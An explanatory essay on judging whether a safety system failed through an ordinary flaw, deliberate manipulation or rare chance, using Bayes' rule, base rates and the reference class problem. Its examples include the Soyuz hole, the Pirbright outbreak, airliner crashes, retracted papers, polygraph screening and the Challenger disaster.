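# Imperfect System, Deliberate Manipulation or Rare Escape: Judging Why a Safety System Failed

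## What are the three explanations, and how can they be compared?

A safety system is anything meant to stop or catch a bad event, such as a filter, a lock, an alarm, a containment laboratory, a test environment or a checking procedure. All of them sometimes fail. When one does, it may have had an ordinary flaw, somebody may have arranged the failure, or the system may be as good as its makers say and this was one of the few cases it was always going to miss. Choosing between these explanations is a problem in the epistemology of explanation, the part of philosophy that asks when the fact that a hypothesis would explain something is a reason to believe it. The choice also affects what to do next, because an engineer can repair a flaw and the police can look for a culprit, but a sound system that had bad luck needs neither a repair nor an investigation.

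On 29 August 2018, the crew of the International Space Station found a small hole in a Russian Soyuz spacecraft docked there. According to Fortune (2018), the hole was two millimetres wide, and the pressure dropped slightly before the crew closed it with tape and sealant. They first thought that a micrometeorite, a tiny piece of space rock, had struck the craft. Other theories soon circulated, including sabotage by a crew member, according to RFE/RL. Then Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said someone had drilled the hole with a "wavering hand", after several attempts. In an interview quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Russia Says Hole in International Space Station Was Drilled*, he left open whether this was "a production defect or some premeditated actions".

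If he was right about the drill, the safety system in question is the inspection of spacecraft before launch. In December, Fortune (2018) reported that technicians had drilled through hulls by accident before, and that inspectors had caught every one of those errors on the ground. Inspectors may miss such errors more often than anyone believed. Inspection may also be as good as its record suggests, and this was the rare error that gets past it. Or somebody may have drilled the hole on purpose, in which case there was no error to catch.

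In October Rogozin said that investigators had ruled out a manufacturing defect. NASA replied that this made the problem an isolated one that did not threaten future production, but did not necessarily mean that anyone had made the hole intentionally. Snopes cites a 2021 report by the Russian outlet RIA Novosti that the investigators had finished and had sent their results to law enforcement. As of January 2024 there was still no proof of who or what made the hole, according to New Space Economy's *Did a NASA Astronaut Sabotage the Soyuz MS-09 Spacecraft in 2018* (2024), which names a production defect and a micrometeoroid as the leading possibilities, although Rogozin had ruled out both in 2018.

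### What each explanation predicts

*Ordinary imperfection* is the explanation that the system has a flaw which makes it fail more often than its makers say, with nobody intending the failure. *Deliberate manipulation* is the explanation that an agent caused or arranged this failure on purpose. *Rare escape* is the explanation that the system works as well as stated, and that this is one of the few failures its stated failure rate allows. The stated failure rate is how often the makers or operators say the system fails. (If they say it never fails, rare escape is not available to them, since a single unarranged failure already proves them wrong.)

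The three explanations differ in what we should expect to happen next. A flaw keeps causing failures until someone repairs it. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, retells the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, who studied childbed fever in a nineteenth-century hospital with two maternity wards. Almost all the women who caught the fever were in one ward, where medical students came straight from autopsies and unknowingly infected them. The infections continued until Semmelweis had the students disinfect their hands, and then the fever in that ward stopped.

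If the cause was manipulation, the system would not have failed when it did if someone had not interfered with it. That person may try again or may already have what they wanted, so a year without another failure is weak evidence against manipulation. An investigator does better to look for earlier signs that somebody had access and used it.

If the failure was a rare escape and nobody changes the system, failures will occur at about the stated rate over enough uses. That prediction is precise, but when the stated rate is very low, checking it can take years of use.

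NASA's statement about the Soyuz hole depends on these differences. A production defect could also be present in spacecraft still on the assembly line, whereas an isolated cause would not be. Sabotage and bad luck are both isolated causes, so ruling out a defect did not establish malice.

### Mixed causes

Failures often have more than one of these causes. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out in Surrey, in southern England, near laboratories at Pirbright that worked with the virus. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) reports that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, traced the outbreak to a combination of broken drainage pipes, heavy rain and missing biosecurity measures. According to VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007), the regulator thought waste water carrying live virus had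 probably leaked from the pipes into the surrounding soil. The regulator's explanation therefore includes both a flaw, the broken pipes, and chance, the heavy rain.

Manipulation mixes with flaws in the same way. If a burglar enters through a back door because he knows its lock doesn't catch, the faulty lock and his decision to break in both help explain the burglary.

In *Competition for Evidential Support*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman considered the general form of this difficulty. His example is a detective, Dan, who is investigating the death of a man called Albert. Dan treats "he died because he was poisoned" and "he died because he was strangled" as rivals, although they do not contradict each other, since a murderer might have done both to make sure. He does not treat "he was poisoned" and "his heart stopped" as rivals, because the poison may have killed Albert by stopping his heart.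 Harman suggested that two explanations compete when using one to fill out the other would turn it into a different explanation from the one the investigator had in mind. He could not say exactly how much can be added to an explanation before it becomes a different one.

The faulty lock is to the burglary what the stopped heart is to the poison. It fills in the method. For calculation, though, nobody has to solve Harman's problem, because one can word the hypotheses so that no two of them can be true together. It takes two questions, asked in a fixed order:

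- Did an agent bring about this failure on purpose? If yes, it counts as deliberate manipulation, whatever flaw the agent used.
- If no, does the system fail more often than its makers say? If yes, the failure counts as ordinary imperfection, even if chance picked the day. If no, it is a rare escape.

Under this wording, the burglary counts as manipulation. Pirbright counts as ordinary imperfection, assuming the site's operators believed their containment was better than it could be with broken pipes. The drawback of this wording is that an investigator who classifies a burglary through a faulty lock as manipulation may forget to fix the lock.

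### Bayes' rule in odds form

With hypotheses that exclude one another, there is a standard way to weigh them. The *prior* of an explanation is its probability before the evidence comes in, and the *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Divide the likelihood under one explanation by the likelihood under another and you have the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how far the evidence favours the first of the two. University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, part of a forensic science text, gives the rule that connects them:

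posterior odds of A to B = likelihood ratio × prior odds of A to B

*Bayes' rule*, in The Book of Statistical Proofs, gives a short proof. The probability of A given the evidence is the likelihood under A times the prior of A, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The same formula holds for B. Dividing one by the other cancels the overall probability of the evidence, which helps because hardly anyone could estimate that probability after a strange accident.

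The rule determines only how far new evidence should shift the prior odds. The prior odds remain a subjective judgement, according to the Dundee text. For safety system failures, the natural starting point is a base rate, meaning how common a cause is among comparable failures.

The rule works for any number of explanations. *Bayes' rule, odds form* applies it to a murder with three named suspects. Green starts at 80%, White at 8% and Mustard at 4%, with the remaining 8% left for explanations not on the list. The weapon turns out to be a wrench. If they had committed a murder, Green would have used a wrench with probability 60%, White with 90% and Mustard with 30%. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 48 to 7.2 to 1.2, or 40 to 6 to 1. The wrench is most likely if White did it, and it strengthens the case against White a little by lowering the odds of Green to White from 10 to 1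 to under 7 to 1, but Green is still by far the most likely murderer.

Without comparing the explanations, we cannot conclude that a system was almost certainly unsound just because the failure had a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a sound one. Sober's *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* gives the example of drawing the seven of hearts from a deck of cards. The draw had a probability of 1 in 52 if the deck was normal and the draw random, but it gives no reason to suspect the deck.

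Sober goes further, using an example from the statistician Richard Royall. An owner has two urns. In one, 2% of the balls are white, and in the other 0.0001% are. A servant brings one of the urns, and the owner draws a white ball. That draw was improbable even from the 2% urn, but it is strong evidence for that urn because it was 20,000 times less probable from the other. So an improbable failure counts against rare escape only if a rival explanation would have made it more probable.

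The same demand applies to anyone who suspects manipulation. Sober criticizes the argument that complex organisms are too improbable under evolution and must therefore have had a designer, because its proponents never say how probable those organisms would be if there were one. Similarly, someone who says a failure was too unlikely to be chance has to estimate how likely a manipulator would have been to produce this failure, at this time and by this route. Without some idea of the manipulator's aims or means, they have no likelihood to put into the rule.

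### The best explanation and the most probable one

In practice, people seldom calculate which explanation is most probable. They ask which one explains the facts best and believe it. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of finding a plate, a cup, breadcrumbs, butter and jam on the kitchen table in the morning and concluding that a housemate had a midnight snack. Other explanations are possible, since a burglar might have stopped to eat, or a housemate might have laid the things out to make you believe in a snack that never happened.

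The staged snack has a very high likelihood, because someone competent who set out to make the table look like the remains of a snack would almost certainly succeed. Its only weakness is its low prior, since hardly anyone does this.

Harman gave this form of inference its modern name in 1965. The chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes his condition that we must be able to reject all the alternative hypotheses before drawing the conclusion. He suggested judging hypotheses by which is simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, and by which explains more, but he didn't define those terms. Lipton later gave a more cautious version, in which we accept the best of the available competing explanations only if it is good enough.

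Lipton also separated two meanings of "best". The likeliest explanation is the most probable one, while the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. For example, saying that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormative power" is very likely correct but explains almost nothing. He argues that scientists treat loveliness as a guide to likeliness. In science that often seems to work, since theories that unify many facts and specify a mechanism tend to have good support.

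Loveliness is a riskier guide when explaining failures of safety systems. Manipulation is a lovely explanation because it supplies a motive, a method and a reason the failure happened on that particular day. Rare escape is about as unlovely as an explanation can be, since it treats the failure only as one of those that happen at a certain rate.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, show where such a preference can go wrong. They take the logarithm of Bayes' rule, which turns its products into sums, and split the result into parts. One part measures how well an explanation predicts each fact on its own, and another measures how well it ties the facts together. The remaining parts cover the explanation's simplicity and any background knowledge that bears on its prior, and do not depend on the facts. Conspiracy theories tend to do extremely well on the parts that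 concern the facts, because they account for stray details and connect everything through hidden plotters. People who find them convincing give too little weight to simplicity and background knowledge. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add that some conspiracy theories turn out to be true, so a story's explanatory appeal does not count against it either.

Philosophers disagree about whether inference to the best explanation is a rival to Bayes' rule. Bas van Fraassen argued that any probabilistic version of it must either agree with the rule, and so be redundant, or depart from it and commit its user to bets that lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews replies from defenders of inference to the best explanation. Others, including Lipton, think it helps set rough priors and likelihoods when there are no statistics. That role is enough for judging failures, because investigators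 can use explanatory thinking to produce the candidate explanations and first estimates of the numbers, then combine those estimates using Bayes' rule.

### An invented example: one failure in 10,000 uses

In an invented example, a gate has a stated failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 uses. People have used it 10,000 times, and it has failed once. There is no other evidence.

Before hearing of the failure, an investigator thinks there is a 90% chance that the stated rate is right and a 10% chance that the true rate is 1 in 10,000. She also thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone tried to manipulate the gate during this period, and a 30% chance that such an attempt would succeed.

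If the gate fails independently with probability p on each use, the probability of exactly one failure in n uses is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Here n is the number of uses on which the failure could have happened, p is the probability of failure on that use, and (1 − p)^(n−1) is the probability that the gate worked on all the others.

- Rare escape: 10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.999999^9,999 = 0.01 × 0.990, or about 0.0099.
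- Ordinary imperfection: 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999^9,999 = 1 × 0.368, or about 0.368.

For manipulation to explain the single failure, the attempt must succeed, which has probability 0.3, and the gate must not also have failed by itself, because then there would be two failures. The chance of no ordinary failure is 0.990 if the stated rate is right and 0.368 if it is not. Weighting these by the investigator's probabilities for the two cases, 90% and 10%, gives 0.928. The likelihood, given an attempt, is therefore 0.3 × 0.928, or about 0.278.

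| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary imperfection | 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.0368 | 80% |
| Rare escape | 0.9 | 0.0099 | 0.0089 | 19% |
| Deliberate manipulation | 0.001 | 0.278 | 0.00028 | 0.6% |

The products add up to about 0.046, and dividing each of them by that total gives the posterior. (The priors add up to slightly more than 1, because the 90% and the 10% should each shrink a little to make room for manipulation. At this precision it makes no difference.)

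The odds form gives the same answer faster. The prior odds of imperfection to rare escape are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 0.368 divided by 0.0099, which is about 37. So after one failure the posterior odds are 37 to 9, or about 4 to 1, and the investigator probably should no longer trust the gate.

The failure is about 28 times more probable under deliberate manipulation than under rare escape. Even after accounting for the failure, manipulation is still about 32 times less probable than rare escape, because its prior probability was so much lower.

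To find out which input matters most, change one at a time and leave the others alone:

| Change | Imperfection | Rare escape | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 19% | 0.6% |
| Doubt about the stated rate is 1%, not 10% | 27% | 71% | 2.1% |
| Doubt about the stated rate is 50% | 97% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| The flawed rate is 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 49% | 1.6% |
| An attempt has a probability of 1 in 100 | 76% | 18% | 5.8% |
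| Any attempt is sure to succeed | 79% | 19% | 2.0% |

The most important input is the 10%, the investigator's doubt about the makers' figure. Ordinary imperfection is more probable than rare escape only if that doubt is above about 2.6%. The assumed size of the flaw also matters a good deal. The example's rate of 1 in 10,000 favors imperfection because it is the rate that makes a single failure in 10,000 uses most probable. An investigator who picked that rate after seeing the count would be fitting the hypothesis to the evidence. The manipulation inputs matter much less. The chance of an attempt would have to be about 1 in 8 for manipulation to be as probable as imperfection. Evidence beyond the count, such as tool marks on the gate, would have its own likelihood ratio and could change this.

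How the gate performs afterwards is also evidence. Suppose nobody repairs it. If it works without failure for another 10,000 uses, the odds of imperfection to rare escape fall from about 4:1 to about 1.5:1, and after 10,000 more uses without failure, rare escape is the more likely of the two. If instead the gate fails exactly once in the next 10,000 uses, and nobody arranged that failure, the odds of imperfection to rare escape rise to about 150:1.

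## How common is deliberate manipulation among failures?

To get a base rate for manipulation, an investigator picks a set of past failures (the reference class), finds out what caused each one, and divides the number of deliberate failures by the total. If a system fails *d* times per million uses because of deliberate acts and *a* times for other reasons, the base rate is *d* / (*d* + *a*).

The rates of deliberate manipulation and ordinary failure are largely unrelated. Manipulation depends on how many people want the system to fail and have access to it, while ordinary failure depends on how well people built it and run it. The share of failures caused by manipulation in one field may therefore be a badly wrong estimate for another.

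Unlike the priors in the gate example, a base rate taken from past failures already accounts for the fact that the system failed. Someone who starts from it should therefore not also multiply by the probability of failure, and should move on to the details of the case.

### Deliberate airliner crashes

Airliners make a good main case because several organisations have counted crashes for decades. The safety system here is everything meant to keep an aircraft from crashing, including maintenance, pilot training and security.

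In 2015, eight accidental airline crashes killed 161 passengers and crew, according to an industry tally in CBS News' *Accidental airplane deaths decline, but deliberate crashes go up*. Another 374 people died when a co-pilot flew a Germanwings airliner into a mountainside in the French Alps and a Metrojet airliner exploded over Egypt, probably because of a bomb. Deliberate acts accounted for two of the ten crashes and 70% of the deaths. They also killed more people than accidents did in 2014, with 537 deaths compared with 436 from accidents.

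The 2014 figure is uncertain because it includes the 239 people aboard Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared on its way to Beijing for unknown reasons. Without them, the deliberate total falls to 298, well below the 436 accident deaths. All 298 were aboard Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine. It isn't clear that this was deliberate in the relevant sense either, because a missile crew that mistakes an airliner for a military aircraft fires on purpose without meaning to kill the passengers. *Missiles Are Now Biggest Killer Of Fliers* (Michaels and Katz, 2024) describes the recent shootdowns of airliners as accidental.

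Crashes by suicidal pilots raise the same difficulty. A 2022 Bloomberg analysis in Insurance Journal found that pilot murder-suicide would be the second-largest category of airline deaths worldwide if the usual statistics included it. It listed four such crashes since 2013, which killed 554 people. Two were fairly clear, because one pilot had locked the other out of the cockpit. These were a LAM Mozambique flight in 2013 (33 deaths) and the Germanwings flight (150). The other two, which account for two-thirds of the deaths, were only suspected. Investigators thought someone had probably diverted Flight 370 on purpose, but did not determine who or why. The other suspected case was a China Eastern flight that dived into a hillside in March 2022, killing 132.

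Murder-suicide accounted for 422 deaths on Western-built jets from 2012 to 2021, or 183 without Flight 370. Bloomberg counted 1,745 deaths from other causes in the same period. These figures exclude the China Eastern crash, which happened later.

The evidence about China Eastern has since grown stronger. AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off* describes flight recorder data that US investigators released in May 2026. The fuel switches for both engines had moved to the cutoff position at the same moment, while the aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet. A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it. But the Chinese authorities have not published a full report, so deliberate manipulation is still only suspected.

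Deaths are also the wrong thing to count for a prior, because an investigator has to explain a crash, and a crash is one event however many people die in it. Cirium's *Airline Safety & Losses Annual Review 2024* (2025), from an aviation data company, gives an average of 3.8 fatal accidents a year on Western-built jets in the 2010s, excluding acts of violence, and about 210 deaths a year. That makes 38 accidents and 2,104 deaths over the decade. Adding the three murder-suicides, with Flight 370 among them, gives these shares:

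| Deliberate crashes included, 2010–2019 | Share of crashes | Share of deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three pilot murder-suicides | 3 of 41 (7%) | 17% |
| The same, plus the Metrojet bombing and Flight 17 | 5 of 43 (12%) | 31% |

The share of deaths is more than twice the share of crashes because a pilot who crashes on purpose usually kills everyone aboard, while many fatal accidents have survivors. The three murder-suicides killed an average of about 141 people, compared with 55 for the average fatal accident.

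### Who does the counting

The share of deliberate crashes in aircraft manufacturers' accident statistics is zero because the manufacturers don't count them. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) excludes sabotage, military action, terrorism and suicide from its definition of an accident, and Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) also excludes hostile acts. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what engineers and airlines should fix, but it means the figures can't be used as a base rate for manipulation.

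Boeing also leaves out crashes whose cause is unknown, and as investigators settle these cases, it adds only the accidents to its statistics. It left EgyptAir Flight 804, which crashed in 2016, out of its summary until an international study group moved the crash from "unknown" to "fire". If the group had found sabotage instead, Boeing would still leave it out.

The largest case still in doubt is Air India Flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 241 people on board. The inquiry was at an advanced stage at the end of November 2026 but had not reported, according to The New Indian Express' *Ahmedabad plane crash probe* (2026). Boeing omits this crash, which is the main reason it counts only 67 deaths on board in 2025, in three fatal accidents. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes it and counts eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths. FlightGlobal, which also includes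 known deliberate acts, counts 11 fatal accidents and 420 deaths. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists 12 fatal accidents and the same number of deaths. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted only four fatal accidents, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Mixed Results* (2026). The counts differ partly because the organisations include different sizes and types of aircraft.

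The deliberate share of fatal aviation events in 2024 depends on the definition used. IATA (2025) reported seven fatal accidents that year. It excluded two aircraft brought down in conflict zones, one in Kazakhstan with 38 deaths and one in Sudan with five, because it treats these as security events. Counting both as deliberate would make the share two in nine. However, Cirium describes the Kazakhstan case in a single sentence as both the year's worst act of violence against civil aviation and an apparently accidental shooting. The same event could therefore be counted as an accident, counted as deliberate or left out.

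Many cases also stay open for years. Flight Safety Foundation found that final reports were available for only about 41% of the fatal airliner accidents from 2020 to 2024. The best an investigator can do with unsettled cases is calculate the base rate twice, once counting the suspected cases as deliberate and once counting them as accidents. For Western-built jets in the 2010s, counting Flight 370 as murder-suicide raises murder-suicide's share of accidents only from 5% to 7%, but it changes the share of deaths much more.

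### Why safer systems have a larger deliberate share

Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer. The table uses Cirium's annual averages for all airliners, which again exclude acts of violence, and adds an invented figure of one deliberate crash every year.

| Period | Fatal accidents a year | Deliberate share, assuming one deliberate crash a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990s | 37.9 | 2.6% |
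| 2000s | 27.4 | 3.5% |
| 2010s | 15.3 | 6.1% |
| 2020–2024 | 7.2 | 12% |

The deliberate share more than quadruples because a has fallen while d has stayed the same. Nobody in the example has become more likely to crash an aircraft deliberately, so a rising deliberate share is not, by itself, evidence of more sabotage. Manipulation still deserves a higher prior when a very reliable system fails than when an unreliable one does, provided that people have the same motives and opportunities to interfere with both.

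Accidents are now so rare that one crash can greatly change a year's figures. If investigators concluded that the Air India crash was deliberate, it would account for 9% of the fatal accidents that FlightGlobal counted in 2025 and 57% of the deaths. A base rate from a single year is therefore nearly useless, and one from ten years is still rough. Older data would add cases, but from a time when aircraft failed much more often.

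### Laboratories and retracted papers

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have a much lower recorded share of deliberate acts. In the United States they must report any theft, loss or release of "select agents", the germs and toxins that the government regulates most strictly. *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (Henkel, Miller and Weyant, 2012) covers the 727 reports made from 2004 to 2010, of which 639 concerned possible releases and 88 possible losses. Eleven workers had caught infections, and there was no confirmed theft.

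That zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the laboratories report on themselves, and someone who secretly takes a sample will not report it. The best-known suspected case also falls just outside the period. In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, and that he had used spores from a flask in his care. He died before any trial. Deliberate releases are probably a very small share of laboratory incidents, but they may be a larger share of those that kill people outside the laboratory.

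Scientific publishing is at the other extreme. Journals ask experts to check papers before publication, and may retract a seriously defective paper that gets through. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct Accounts for the Majority of Retracted Scientific Publications*, examined 2,047 retracted papers in biomedicine and the life sciences and attributed 67.4% of the retractions to misconduct and 21.3% to error. The misconduct figure includes plagiarism and publishing the same work twice, which need not make a result false. But fraud or suspected fraud alone accounted for 43.4%, about twice as much as error.

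A year earlier, Steen had published a study of 742 retractions that seemed to show the reverse. It attributed about a quarter to fraud and the rest to error or undisclosed reasons. He had relied on the journals' retraction notices. For the later paper, he and his co-authors also consulted other sources, including reports by the US Office of Research Integrity, and found that some notices had concealed fraud.

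The 67.4% is a base rate for retracted papers, so it doesn't show that a wrong paper is probably fraudulent. Retracted papers are an unrepresentative sample of wrong papers. Honest mistakes often go unnoticed, and when an author does find one, the journal may print a correction instead. Fraud is much more likely to lead to a retraction once discovered. The share among all papers with wrong results could therefore be far lower.

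### One failure, many reference classes

The last example illustrates a general difficulty. In *The Logic of Chance*, the nineteenth-century logician John Venn pointed out that any single thing belongs to an indefinite number of classes. He imagined that nine in ten English people who moved to Madeira suffered for it, while nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefited. Both figures could be true, but John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, would have a 10% chance of benefiting according to the first and a 90% chance according to the second. Neither figure is the rate for English people with consumption.

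Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, called this the problem of the reference class. In *The Theory of Probability*, he advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This is sensible, but narrower classes tend to have less reliable statistics, because each detail added to the description of a case leaves fewer past cases that match.

Airliner crashes show how quickly an investigator can run out of relevant cases. If a Boeing 737-800 fell from cruising height and crashed tomorrow, an investigator might want to know how often pilots cause such crashes on purpose. Boeing lists 31 fatal accidents for 2016–2025. This example adds China Eastern to that list, assumes the crash was deliberate, and leaves out the shootdowns and Air India.

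- Among all fatal crashes and accidents, the deliberate share is 1 in 32, or 3%.
- Only three of Boeing's 31 accidents happened at cruise, as China Eastern did. Within this class the share is 1 in 4, or 25%.
- In two of those three accidents, one person died and the aircraft landed safely. The third was EgyptAir Flight 804, the one now classed as a fire. Among aircraft that actually crashed from cruise, then, the share is 1 in 2, or 50%.

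If the China Eastern crash had another cause, all three shares drop to zero. The second and third classes are clearly more relevant to the new crash than the first, but they contain almost no information.

An investigator can instead keep the broad class for the prior and treat the details as evidence. The prior odds that the crash was deliberate are then 1 to 31. The one deliberate crash happened at cruise, as did 3 of the 31 accidents, so the likelihood ratio for a crash at cruise is 1 divided by 3/31, or about 10. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, the same as before. Narrowing the class and updating on the detail are the same calculation, so an investigator who does both counts the detail twice.

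The advantage of the second method is that an investigator can base a likelihood on evidence from outside the same tiny set of cases. To estimate how often a suicidal pilot would choose to crash from cruising altitude, she can use older crashes, crashes of small aircraft, and what psychologists know about such pilots. The result will still be uncertain, but she will know it's an estimate, whereas she could mistake "1 in 4" for an established fact.

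*The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that changing one's theory of probability does not avoid the reference class problem. The problem is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, since a frequency needs a class. But people who treat probability as a degree of belief must also decide which frequencies should guide that belief, or else admit that any prior is as good as any other. Hájek holds that probabilities are always conditional on something. There is a probability that the crash was deliberate given that it was a jet, and another given that it was a jet at cruise, and neither contradicts the other. This removes the puzzle of which is the event's true probability, but an investigator still has to decide which one to act on.

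Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* compares someone a doctor tests for a disease at random with someone who comes in with a distinctive rash and a high fever. The disease is far more common among people with those symptoms, so a positive test is more likely to be correct for the second person.

### Looking for rare manipulators

When manipulators are rare, they are hard to find even with a fairly good test. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, covered the use of lie detectors to screen staff at government laboratories. It gave a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, tested with a polygraph more accurate than the reviewers thought real screening was likely to be.

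| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to accuse few innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, 1,606 people fail and only 8 of them are spies, about 1 in 200. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A spy fails with probability 80% and an innocent person with probability 16%, so the likelihood ratio is 5 and the posterior odds are 5 to 999. With the second setting, a failed test is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 51, but still only about 1 in 20 of those who fail are spies, and eight of the ten spies pass.

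Police in Cardiff had the same problem in 2017, when they used face recognition on about 170,000 football fans. Scientific American reports that the software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches for persons of interest, and 2,297 of those flags were wrong.

An investigator looking into a failure usually starts from a higher base rate of manipulation than someone screening a workforce, because something has already gone wrong. How much higher depends on the field. Suppose she finds a clue that is five times as probable if somebody arranged the failure as if nobody did, which makes it as strong as failing the first polygraph test. For an employee picked at random from the 10,000, evidence of that strength gives a 0.5% probability of being a spy. For a crash of a Western-built jet, starting from the 7% share of pilot murder-suicides in the 2010s, it gives about a 28% probability of pilot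 murder-suicide. For a retracted paper, starting from odds of 2 to 1 for fraud over error, it gives a 91% probability of fraud.

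## Was the failure bad luck, or is the system worse than its makers say?

Deliberate acts cause a minority of failures in most fields, so an investigator usually has to choose between rare escape and ordinary imperfection. The investigator can start by working out how many times the system would have failed by now if it were as good as its makers say.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and no use affects the next. It then works on all of n uses with probability (1 − p)^n, an expression that Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, apply to safety software such as the protection system of a nuclear plant. Otherwise it fails at least once:

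probability of at least one failure in n uses = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a stated failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the formula gives:

| Uses | Probability of at least one failure |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A lock that fails once in a million uses, and is used four times a day, has only about a 7% chance of failing in 50 years. But if the manufacturer has sold a million of them, about four fail every day. The manufacturer should expect these failures, even though each one will astonish the lock's owner.

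The investigator should decide which uses to count based on the suspected flaw. If the design may be bad, he should count the uses of all million locks, and four failures a day is the rate the makers promised. If this one lock may have left the factory with a defect, he should count only its own uses and ask how often the factory lets a defective lock through.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but they often aren't. A lock that jams only in hard frost could pass a whole summer of tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

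### Challenger

In January 1986, on the 25th shuttle flight, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, and a flare reached the external fuel tank.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

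The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 0.00025 (1 − 0.99999^25) using the managers' figure and about 0.22 (1 − 0.99^25) using the engineers'. A loss was therefore about 890 times as likely if the engineers' figure was right. Someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure and given the engineers' figure the other 1% should have been only about 10% sure of the managers' figure after the accident.

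This slightly overstates the evidence, because it ignores the 24 safe flights that came first. A safe flight has a probability of 0.99999 on the managers' figure and 0.99 on the engineers', so each one favours the managers by a factor of about 1.01, and all 24 together by about 1.27. The loss favours the engineers by a factor of 1,000. Dividing 1,000 by 1.27 gives a likelihood ratio of about 790 in the engineers' favour. It would take nearly 700 safe flights to cancel out one loss. The shuttle made 135 flights in all, two of which ended in disaster.

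The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* gives a different figure for the agency's earlier confidence. Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's director of shuttle operations, said the estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000. That would reduce the ratio from 890 to about 89, which would still turn odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the estimate into about 10 to 1 against it.

One failure is much less useful for estimating the true failure rate. The table gives the probability that the first loss would happen on exactly the 25th flight.

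| True risk per flight | Probability that the first loss is on flight 25 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 0.80% |
| 1 in 25 | 1.50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.098% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.010% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% |

The accident fits a risk of 1 in 10 and a risk of 1 in 100 equally well. For risks well below 1 in 100, the accident's probability falls almost in proportion to the risk, so the accident counts about ten times more heavily against a claimed risk of 1 in 10,000 than against one of 1 in 1,000.

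The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a Florida Today report on a NASA study that, in hindsight, put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If so, the chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss was about 7%, and NASA had been lucky until Challenger. According to *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and it fell substantially only after the accidents revealed them.

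The managers' figure should have seemed unlikely from the start. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring this below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They seem to have treated a safety requirement as an estimate of the shuttle's actual safety.

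There had also been warnings on earlier flights, when hot gas eroded O-rings that were designed not to erode. One ring had eroded only a third as deep as it took to make a ring fail in a test, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it stays up. An investigator should look for partial failures like these, because they are usually more common than disasters and can reveal a flaw earlier.

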